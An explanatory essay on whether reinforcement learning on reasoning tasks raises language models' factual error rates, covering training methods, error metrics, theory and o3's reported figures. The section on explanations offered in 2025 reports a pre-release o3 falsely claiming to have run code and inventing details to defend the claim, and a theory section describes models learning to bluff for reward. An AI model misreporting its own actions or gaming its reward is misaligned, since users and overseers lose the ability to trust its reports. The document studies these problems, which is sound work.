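# Could reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks increase factual errors in language models?

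## What the hypothesis says and how factual errors are counted

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a language model that did better than its predecessor, o1, at mathematics and programming. But on questions about people, o3 gave false answers about twice as often as o1 (33% versus 16%).

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from existing text. When it presents a false statement as fact, researchers call this a factual error or a hallucination. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. OpenAI taught them to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) credited much of o3's strength to more of this training, so it is natural to ask whether the additional training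 also caused the false answers. In the system card, the safety document released with o3, OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research.

### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model's training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) well. Most of the model's parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce without a search engine or a document, comes from this stage.

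Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers call this stage a cold start when the examples contain written-out reasoning and prepare the model for reinforcement learning. If another model wrote the examples, the process is distillation.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*. The model samples answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. They gave ten points for a verified answer and zero for anything else. They used about 30,000 prompts, mostly mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and ran this stage last, after SFT and a round of training on preferences between answers.

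A model might be asked for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers. It writes a solution that ends with a number in a set place, such as a box, and a checking program compares that number with the correct answer, 400. A solution that ends in 400 earns the reward even if the reasoning is clumsy or partly wrong. A solution that ends in 390 or "I am not sure" earns nothing. In a programming task, the model might have to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The checking program then runs the function on lists prepared in advance and compares the results with the correct ones. A reward that depends only on the end product is called an outcome reward.

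These rewards are often turned into weight changes by GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, adjusts for how widely the rewards vary, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the answers succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. When the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO applies the same adjusted reward to every token in an answer, including the reasoning. A further term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

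The best-known demonstration is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI took a pretrained model, skipped SFT, and applied GRPO with 16 answers per question, rewarding only a correct final result and a tidy format. The share of problems that the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved at the first attempt on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every 400 steps, the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model, so the penalty for drift did not keep the model close to its original state for long. They also acknowledged that performance was limited in areas such as writing and open-domain question answering because the training focused narrowly on reasoning tasks. This limitation hints that such training could increase factual errors, but it concerns usefulness in general, and a model that had never had SFT would probably handle ordinary questions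 poorly anyway.

### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that training a checkpoint (the saved weights of a model at one moment in training) with RLVR on mathematics, code or similar tasks causes the model to state more falsehoods in reply to factual questions than it would have without that training. This could be true for several quite different reasons.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks might make a model lose facts. Training adjusts weights to improve algebra, for example, and some of those weights may also help store birth dates and capital cities. An update that improves algebra could damage the model's recall of these facts, and the reward would not reflect the damage because no training question asks for them. A model that forgets a date and says it does not know is less useful but no less truthful, so lost facts increase errors only if the model keeps answering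 questions about them.

Alternatively, the model could keep its factual knowledge but guess more often. Under the reward that Lambert and colleagues used, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both receive zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining (declining to answer). Guessing is sensible and harmless in a mathematics exercise, but if the habit carries over to a question about an obscure politician's birthplace, the model will confidently invent an answer. Whether it carries over is uncertain, since a model could learn to guess at sums and still abstain on questions about politicians.

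The model may also make more factual errors simply because it says more. DeepSeek-AI found that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, without any instruction to do so. Suppose a model used to make ten claims in an answer, nine of them true, and now makes thirty, of which 27 are true. The share of true claims is the same, but the reader gets three false claims instead of one. OpenAI reported that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" than o1, and so made both more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. Longer reasoning traces don't necessarily lead to longer final answers, so this explanation has to be checked on the answers themselves. Longer reasoning could also make individual claims less reliable. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), summarizing earlier studies, lists unsupported claims that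 enter during reasoning and early mistakes that grow as the trace continues.

Finally, training might teach the model falsehoods that it made up itself. For example, in a word problem about climbers on Mount Everest, a trace might state the wrong height for the mountain, never use the figure, and reach the right answer. The answer passes the check, and because GRPO gives equal credit to every token, it makes the whole trace more likely, including the wrong height. One such trace should matter very little, but if the same false statement keeps appearing in successful traces, the model could start to repeat it elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the new errors should match false statements in the rewarded traces, as well as being more frequent.

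These mechanisms can operate together. A model that has lost some facts and also become more likely to guess would make more factual errors than a model with only one of these changes.

An alternative to all of these explanations is that some other difference between the models, rather than RLVR, may be responsible. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a stronger reasoning model with more factual errors may also have been trained with different data or rewards, or tested on different questions. Developers change many of these things at once, so a label such as "SFT plus RL" describes a whole training recipe and does not isolate a cause.

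Several things changed at once in o3, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning hard to isolate. According to OpenAI, the company increased both the computing used in training and the amount of reasoning before an answer about tenfold, taught the model to use tools such as web search, and completely rebuilt its safety training data. The new safety data has no obvious connection with reasoning, but it could change how readily the model declines a question about a person. Tool training is also reinforcement learning, but it might accustom the model to looking facts up, which would put it at a disadvantage on a test without search. Nobody outside the company can say whether either of these effects occurred. Some comparisons also involve models of different sizes. OpenAI expected its smaller model o4-mini to do worse than o1 on questions about people, because smaller models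 have less world knowledge.

Open models are easier to inspect, but their training can also involve several stages. The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on thousands of cold-start examples, a round of reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on reasoning and other material, and another round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If R1 makes more errors than its base model, any of these stages could be the cause. The smaller models that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1 learned to reason by imitation, so their errors are evidence about imitating a reasoning model and only indirectly about RLVR.

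A matched comparison, in which only the factor under test differs, would settle the question. For training experiments, Yu and colleagues ask for the same starting model, the same training choices except the one being tested, and the same test questions and graders. They add that a study without these controls leaves the question unresolved and does not show that the training is harmless.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

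The explanations predict different patterns of error, so it matters which errors a study counts and what it divides them by. Each of a model's replies can be graded as right, wrong or an abstention. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and the *error rate* is the share it gets wrong. *Precision* is the share of right answers among the questions the model attempted. Another common measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or abstained on.

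Here is an invented example, with one model before training and two possible outcomes afterwards.

| | Before training | After more guessing | After loss of knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 40 | 44 | 30 |
| Wrong | 10 | 51 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 44% | 30% |
| Error rate | 10% | 51% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 46% | 60% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 17% | 91% | 29% |

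In the case of more guessing, the model answers 45 questions on which it used to abstain, getting 4 right and 41 wrong. Accuracy rises slightly and precision falls from 80% to 46%, though the model has lost no knowledge. In the case of lost knowledge, the model gets 10 questions wrong that it used to get right, and it abstains as often as before.

The error rate alone can't show whether a model is guessing or forgetting, because it rises in both cases. Precision falls in both, and the measure in the last row rises in both, although far more steeply with guessing. Accuracy does distinguish them, since it rises to 44% when the model guesses and falls to 30% when it forgets. The number of abstentions also differs, dropping from 50 to 5 with guessing but staying at 50 with forgetting.

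In real cases, a model may both lose knowledge and guess more. Suppose it loses ten facts and also guesses on those 45 questions. If four guesses are correct, accuracy is 34%, which understates the loss. If ten are correct, accuracy is 40%, the same as before training, which hides the loss completely. One remedy is to make both models answer every question, so that a difference in willingness to answer can't hide a difference in knowledge. Error counts also miss forgetting that leads to abstention. If the model had abstained on the ten facts it lost and on the 45 questions, the error rate would have stayed at 10%.

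Studies use the phrase "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which presents a test of knowledge and reliability, reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. These figures fit the measure in the last row of the table, wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, which would mean that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The 81% cannot be the share of wrong answers among all questions, or among the questions the model answered, because the model got 39% of all questions right and so neither share could exceed 61%.

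The same paper gives Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which works out to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Precision was roughly 44% for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku, so their answers were about equally likely to be right, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's. Nearly all of the difference in hallucination rate comes from how often the models declined to answer.

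Some studies use a single combined score. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, as do later tests such as the one in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025). In the invented example, the F-score falls from 53% to 45% when the model guesses more and to 40% when it loses knowledge. The model that guesses more therefore ranks above the one that lost knowledge, although it made 31 more false statements. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score can favour guessing, and suggest instead subtracting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. With a nine-point penalty, a model breaks even only when 90% of its answers are right, and none of the eight models they tested met that standard. They admit that the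 choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and any single score hides the split between wrong answers and abstentions that is needed here.

### What the main tests contain

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). TriviaQA, an older set from 2017, is too easy for current models. OpenAI based PersonQA, a set of questions about people, on publicly available facts and used it for the figures on o3 and o1.

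A question set's difficulty affects what it can measure. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. Error rates on it are therefore much higher than a user would see with everyday questions, and they are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how often either is wrong in general use. Hard questions also mean that a model must often choose between guessing and abstaining. On an easy set, the model knows most of the answers, so a drop in its score after training is more likely to mean that it has lost some of that knowledge.

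The wording of the prompt can also affect the error rate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a sample from the AA-Omniscience test, whose 6,000 questions cover six fields, including law and health. The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. A model that abstains after being told this might otherwise guess, so error rates obtained with different prompts are hard to compare.

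The number of errors also depends on the grading rules. In the original SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. For example, when asked which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, a reply that names the right man but adds that another may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, treats a hedged reply that offers several candidates without settling on one as not attempted. The same reply could be an error under one set of rules and an abstention under the other. This difference matters for reasoning models because their training may change how they phrase doubt.

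All these sets ask for short answers. Long answers, such as a biography or an explanation of a disease, may contain dozens of claims, and a grader has to identify and check each one. Precision is then measured over claims instead of questions, and the number of claims has to be reported with it. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish a model that only writes more from one that has become less careful. Wei and colleagues considered it an open question whether a model that does well on short questions also does well in long answers.

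In other tests, the model must answer from a supplied document. Yu and colleagues distinguish factuality, which is whether a claim is correct, from source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied evidence supports it. If a model summarises a company's annual report and adds the chief executive's age from memory, that addition is unsupported even if the age is right. If it copies a wrong sales figure from the report, the statement is supported but false. A rise in unsupported statements after RLVR would therefore be a change in behaviour, but it would not show that the model makes more false claims about the world.

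## What theory predicts when only correct answers are rewarded

Language models state falsehoods even before reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace these errors to pretraining, then argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages answers such as "I don't know". Their argument is about tests rather than RLVR, but it is relevant here because outcome rewards often use the same scoring.

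### Why rare facts lead to errors

A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can reliably give the date only if its training text contained it. Einstein's birthday appears in that text many times, but a less famous person's may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's own birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

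Kalai and colleagues calculate how often this should happen. They imagine *N* training examples, each of which pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the whole set, divided by *N*. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

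Here *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures a kind of mismatch between the model and its training text. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The model's error rate should then be at least 18% minus δ.

Singletons indicate how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of new birthday questions from the same source will concern people who are not in the sample. The model has no information about these people's birthdays, and nearly every date it could name is wrong.

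A model could still say "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to match its training text, so it abstains about as often as the text does rather than whenever it lacks the knowledge. The term δ accounts for abstention by measuring the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it treats as likely and the total probability that the text gives to those same responses. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

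*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives a similar bound but does not consider abstention. If a model can abstain, later training can remove errors by teaching it when to decline. For this reason, OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception.

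Some errors come from a poor method rather than a missing fact. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning training may therefore reduce errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text. Without a search engine, a model's best response to such a question is to abstain.

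### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. Guessing therefore earns a higher score on average than abstaining, as it does under the reward that Lambert and colleagues used, and a developer who chooses between models by their test scores will tend to prefer one that guesses when unsure to one that abstains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, again identifies next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests as the two sources of the problem.

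A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost λ points. Answering then earns, on average,

*q* − (1 − *q*)λ

Abstaining earns zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with a one-point penalty and 75% with a three-point penalty. A threshold of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, so that a model does not lose points for being more or less cautious than an unstated rule requires.

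This arithmetic describes what a perfect test-taker would do, but a model in training doesn't calculate its expected score. Benchmarks affect the model only through developers' choices, whereas an outcome reward changes its weights directly. Whether that reward teaches the model to guess therefore depends on how the updates change its behavior.

### What one GRPO group teaches

Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. In GRPO, a reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The table shows the advantages when a wrong answer earns 0 and when it earns −1.

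| Replies | Advantage of each, wrong = 0 | Total, wrong = 0 | Advantage of each, wrong = −1 | Total, wrong = −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 right | +0.875 | +0.875 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 wrong | −0.125 | −0.625 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| All 6 answers | | **+0.25** | | **−1.0** |
| 2 abstentions | −0.125 | **−0.25** | +0.5 | **+1.0** |

With no penalty, the average reward is 0.125. The six answers have a combined advantage of +0.25 and the two abstentions −0.25, so the update pushes the model towards answering, even though five of the six answers were wrong. With the penalty, the average is −0.5 and the update pushes the model towards abstaining. GRPO's usual adjustment for the spread of rewards changes the size of these combined advantages but not their signs.

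The unpenalized reward discourages each wrong answer as much as each abstention, so the whole push towards answering comes from the single right answer. If all six answers had been wrong, every reward would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. With the penalty, the same six wrong answers and two abstentions would have produced a push of +1.5 towards abstaining. The unpenalized reward can therefore discourage the model from abstaining on questions it sometimes gets right, without ever encouraging it to abstain on questions it always gets wrong.

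### From one group to a whole training run

Training consists of thousands of such groups, and an update from one question also affects how the model answers the others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derived a condition that determines which way the combined updates push a model, then trained small models to test it.

One of their tasks is to judge whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers BUGGY, it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. CORRECT is harder to check, since passing some tests doesn't prove that a function has no bugs. The model therefore receives a fixed reward *b* for any answer of CORRECT, and a reward *r*, which can be larger or smaller than *b*, for BUGGY with a valid counterexample. For example, a function that should compute 1 + 4 × 2 might mistakenly compute 1 + 3 × 2. If the model calls this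 function correct, it still receives *b*, and the researchers call this a bluff.

On a buggy function, the model can bluff for a certain reward of *b* or attempt a counterexample, which earns *r* with probability *p*. Whenever a group contains both kinds of reply, the expected update favours the attempt if its average reward, *pr*, is greater than *b*. In one experiment, a coding model with 3 billion parameters found valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts. With *b* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.388, an attempt was worth 0.285 on average, slightly less than the bluff. After 100 steps of training, the model called none of the buggy functions buggy.

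The full condition also takes account of the functions that really are correct. On these, CORRECT is the right verdict, and training it there makes the model more likely to say CORRECT everywhere, including on buggy functions. A training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions when

*pr/b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ/*W*ₜ) × (*c/b*)

In this version, *p* is a weighted success rate that counts mainly the buggy functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. The other terms describe the pull from the correct functions:

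- *W*ₒ and *W*ₜ measure how unsettled the model's verdicts are on correct and buggy functions respectively. A function whose verdict is a coin flip adds a quarter to the total, and one that always gets the same verdict adds nothing.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on a correct function. In the code task this equals *b*, so *c/b* is 1.
- *s* is how strongly an update on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy functions. It would be 0 if the model judged the two kinds independently and 1 if it treated them alike.

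For the coder, *s* was 0.89 and *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. At the start of training, an attempt therefore had to be worth almost twice as much as a bluff for honesty to rise. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, *W*ₒ shrinks and κ falls, until the condition is again close to *pr/b* > 1. This explains why some runs get worse before improving. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's detection of buggy functions fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps, then climbed back to 39% by step 100.

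The success rate can also change. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two ways of rewarding a model on logic puzzles, in which it says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. A checker rewarded a verdict of "doesn't follow" only when the model's supporting work was valid, while a lottery rewarded that verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was initially the same, but only the checker's would rise if the model improved.

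The difference was large when *pr/b* started at 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. Under the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above the threshold. All four checked runs first became less honest and then recovered, and after 160 steps they gave the honest verdict on 68–85% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. All four lottery runs ended at 0–1%. Across nine matched pairs that started below the threshold, five checked runs ended at least 60% honest, and every lottery run ended at 20% or less.

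The researchers tried seven combinations of task and starting model. For each, the table gives the nearest ratio at which every checked run collapsed (ended at most 20% honest) and the nearest at which every checked run survived (ended at least 60% honest).

| Task and starting model | *p* before training | *pr/b* at which runs collapsed | *pr/b* at which runs survived |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
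| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run that started above 1 had collapsed by the end. That is a respectable result for a prediction that uses only a success rate measured before training, but many of the entries rest on a single run and the brackets for code are wide. A higher reward for the honest verdict doesn't always help. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only about half of the correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74%.

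### When the safe option is "I don't know"

The last row of the table addresses guessing most directly. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and told it that it could answer "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer.

Adding λ to all three rewards leaves every advantage unchanged, because the group average rises by the same amount. The reward is then 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The certain reward *b* is therefore the one for "I don't know", and the condition determines when the model keeps answering. There is no second class of problems on which abstaining is correct, so κ is zero and the condition becomes *p*(1 + λ)/λ > 1. This is the same as *p* > λ/(1 + λ), the threshold for a single question under a penalty. In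 this setting, a "collapse" means that the model answers "I don't know" to questions it can work out.

Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, two runs ended up abstaining on 1% and 3% of new problems, compared with 2% before training. At four times the break-even penalty, both runs abstained on at least 99%, including every problem the model had previously solved in all eight attempts. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of problems, because within 40 steps its accuracy rose above the level needed to break even at that penalty.

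An ideal test-taker would have decided each problem separately, answering those it could solve and declining the rest. These models' choices varied much less from problem to problem. Under a high penalty they abstained on easy problems, and under a low one they answered most of the problems on which their chance of success was below the threshold. So the habit of answering or abstaining can spread from one problem to another, at least among word problems with the same instructions. In ordinary RLVR λ is zero, so the threshold is also zero.

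### Noisy updates, exploration and confident errors

Li and Ng (2025) offer a different theory in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They wanted to explain why reasoning models made more errors than ordinary ones in their comparison, and to motivate a training method that also rewards factual reasoning steps. Their analysis assumes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It uses REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the weights to make each reply more likely, in proportion to that reply's reward. Unlike GRPO, this version does not subtract a group average from the reward.

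Li and Ng first consider noise in the updates. On a hard question, most updates are zero and a few are large. Li and Ng show that the variance of the update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly, and conclude that the variance is extremely high when *p* is small. Taken literally, this is wrong, since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. But the noise does grow relative to the average update as *p* falls. The standard deviation equals the average when *p* is 50% and is about ten times the average when *p* is 1%. That would make training slow and erratic on hard questions, but noise alone gives no reason to expect more false statements than true ones.

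The next cause Li and Ng propose is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. The model has to keep trying varied answers to find rare correct ones, and they argue that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. They assume that every unexplored answer must keep some minimum probability, and prove that entropy must then stay above some minimum too. This is a condition for successful exploration, but the reward does not enforce it. They acknowledge that maximizing the immediate reward has the opposite effect, favoring answers that already work. Also, a model that tries many approaches to a mathematics problem won't necessarily give many different answers when asked for someone's birthday.

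Finally, they show that a model can become stuck on a wrong answer, a state they call a spurious local optimum. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it never receives a reward, so no update corrects the answer. GRPO has the same weakness when every answer in a group is wrong. *DEEPO* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, identifies the same problem and adds the beginnings of expert solutions to the model's attempts on hard questions.

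This argument is sound, but it explains only why training fails to correct an error, not why training would create one. A wrong answer receives no reward, so a model in this state must have started there or reached it through updates from other questions. The analysis also leaves out abstentions, so it cannot predict whether a model will guess more. It is consistent with Li and Ng's broader complaint that an outcome reward ignores false claims made before the final answer, but none of the three theorems models such claims.

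### Whether guessing would spread to factual questions

Rewarding only correct answers can directly discourage a model from abstaining only if the model abstains during training, and in mathematics it seldom does. This condition is easy to overlook when arguing informally from these theories that reinforcement learning increases factual errors. Chris Hay, an IBM engineer commenting in IBM Think on the work of Kalai and colleagues, compared reinforcement learning to giving a cookie for each right answer and said that this reinforces a model's inability to say "I don't know".

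In Bottman and Oblomkov's derivation, if a model abstains on a question with probability *h*, the expected push from that question's group of replies is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*). The push is strongest when *h* is one half and about 13 times weaker when *h* is 2%. The abstention rate on GSM8K before training was 2%, even with instructions that offered the option. If every reply had a 2% chance of being an abstention, about 15% of groups of eight would contain one. With a 0.1% chance, fewer than 1% would. Typical mathematics prompts don't invite the model to abstain, so the actual rate may be closer to 0.1% than to 2%.

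Training can make abstention less likely even if the model never abstains during training. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so when successful solutions become more likely, other replies, which can include abstentions, must become less likely overall. Training might also reinforce general habits, such as ending every reply with a definite answer, that could affect replies to factual questions. But to increase factual errors, these effects would have to carry over from a problem about trains to a question about a politician's birthplace.

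Training on one kind of question affects answers to another to the extent that the weight changes affecting each kind overlap. In Bottman and Oblomkov's derivation, the effect on a second question is the push from the first multiplied by this overlap. They measured strong overlap within their code and logic tasks, where *s* was between 0.89 and 1.03, but did not measure it between mathematics and factual questions. They also cite work in which reinforcement learning updates for different tasks hardly overlapped. Their derivation also assumes that the model chooses its verdict at the start of a reply, but a reasoning model may decide to abstain only after a long trace.

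The theory is therefore compatible with mathematics training leaving a model as cautious in answering questions about birthdays as it was before, or making it much less cautious.

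## Error rates reported for released models

OpenAI's system card for o3 reports both accuracy and the rate of false answers. Together, these figures show how much of the increase in false answers from o1 to o3 came from o3 answering questions that o1 would have declined.

### How o3's errors differ from o1's

OpenAI tested o1, o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA and SimpleQA. It did not specify exactly what the denominator of its hallucination rate was, but the figures are consistent with the percentage of all questions that a model answered incorrectly. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini answered 20% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 79%, which leaves 1% for abstentions. OpenAI later reported a 1% abstention rate for that model. The last two columns of the table are based on this interpretation.

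| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

OpenAI's o1 model attempted 63 of every 100 questions about people. Its o3 model attempted 92, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. This fits OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims overall.

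But o3's answers were also less reliable. If o3 had attempted 92 questions with o1's precision, it would have got about 23 wrong instead of 33. So about 7 of the 17 extra errors came from attempting more questions, and the other 10 came from lower precision.

o3's precision could have fallen without any loss of knowledge, because the questions that o1 declined were probably harder, and a model that starts answering them should be right less often. A net gain of 12 right answers from 29 additional attempts is also far more than random guesses at dates and places would produce. Still, o3 could have lost some facts that o1 knew and made up for them with lucky guesses or newly learned facts. Checking this would require both models' answers to each question, but OpenAI published only totals.

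The remark also does not explain why o3 became more likely to answer. Reinforcement learning could have led it to guess more, but so could the other changes that OpenAI made at the same time.

On SimpleQA, o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, which left little room for o3 to attempt more. The error rate rose by 7 percentage points on SimpleQA, which OpenAI called a minor effect, and by 17 points on PersonQA. We would expect this difference if most of the increase came from a greater willingness to answer. Accuracy also rose on both tests, whereas a large loss of knowledge should have lowered it.

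On PersonQA, o4-mini had an error rate of 48%, compared with 14.8% for o3-mini, an earlier small reasoning model. Small size therefore can't be the whole reason for o4-mini's high error rate. A small model can keep its error rate low by declining to answer some questions.

Outsiders can't check how hard PersonQA's questions are or how the grader treats a long answer that contains one mistake. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

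### Explanations offered in 2025

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found a different kind of falsehood when it tested a pre-release version of o3. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations in which the model claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, o3 often made up more details to defend them. In one conversation it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

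These are false statements about the model's own actions, so a loss of facts about the world can't explain them. Chowdhury and colleagues also found such claims more often in o-series models than in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they tested, and suggested several causes connected with reasoning training. Outcome rewards may encourage blind guessing. Pretending to run code might also help a model reach correct answers during training, for instance by making it work through a program line by line, but mislead users after release.

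Transluce also suggested that some errors may come from how OpenAI runs the o-series models, which lose access to their earlier reasoning traces once a reply is finished. If a user then asks how the model found an answer, the model can no longer see that reasoning and may invent a plausible method instead of admitting this. Chowdhury told TechCrunch that reinforcement learning might amplify problems that standard post-training usually reduces but doesn't remove. These were all hypotheses, and Transluce had no earlier checkpoint of o3 on which to test them.

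Halstead and Westover proposed an explanation based on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to train o-series models to follow the company's rules. The model first imitates examples of reasoning about the rules. It then goes through reinforcement learning in which another model grades its replies without seeing the reasoning traces, so the grader can't tell whether the model ran a search it claims to have run. The reward comes from a judgment about rules, not from checking a mathematical answer. If Halstead and Westover are right, reinforcement learning caused these inventions, but RLVR may not have.

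The wording of the request also matters. In one of Halstead and Westover's prompts, a comment implied that 6,340,427 was prime. When they removed it, the replies tended to become more truthful.

In May 2025 Cade Metz and Karen Weise reported in the *New York Times* that hallucinations were getting worse as models became more powerful. They quoted Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, who said that the way companies train these systems makes them focus on one task and start to forget others. Neural networks can forget in this way, but the o3 figures only weakly support this explanation. The model's accuracy rose on both of OpenAI's tests, and the most noticeable change was that it stopped abstaining.

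### Whether errors kept rising

Before error rates rose with o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models had made fewer errors than its earlier non-reasoning models. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 61% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly and left 1% unanswered, while o1-preview answered 48% wrongly and left 9% unanswered.

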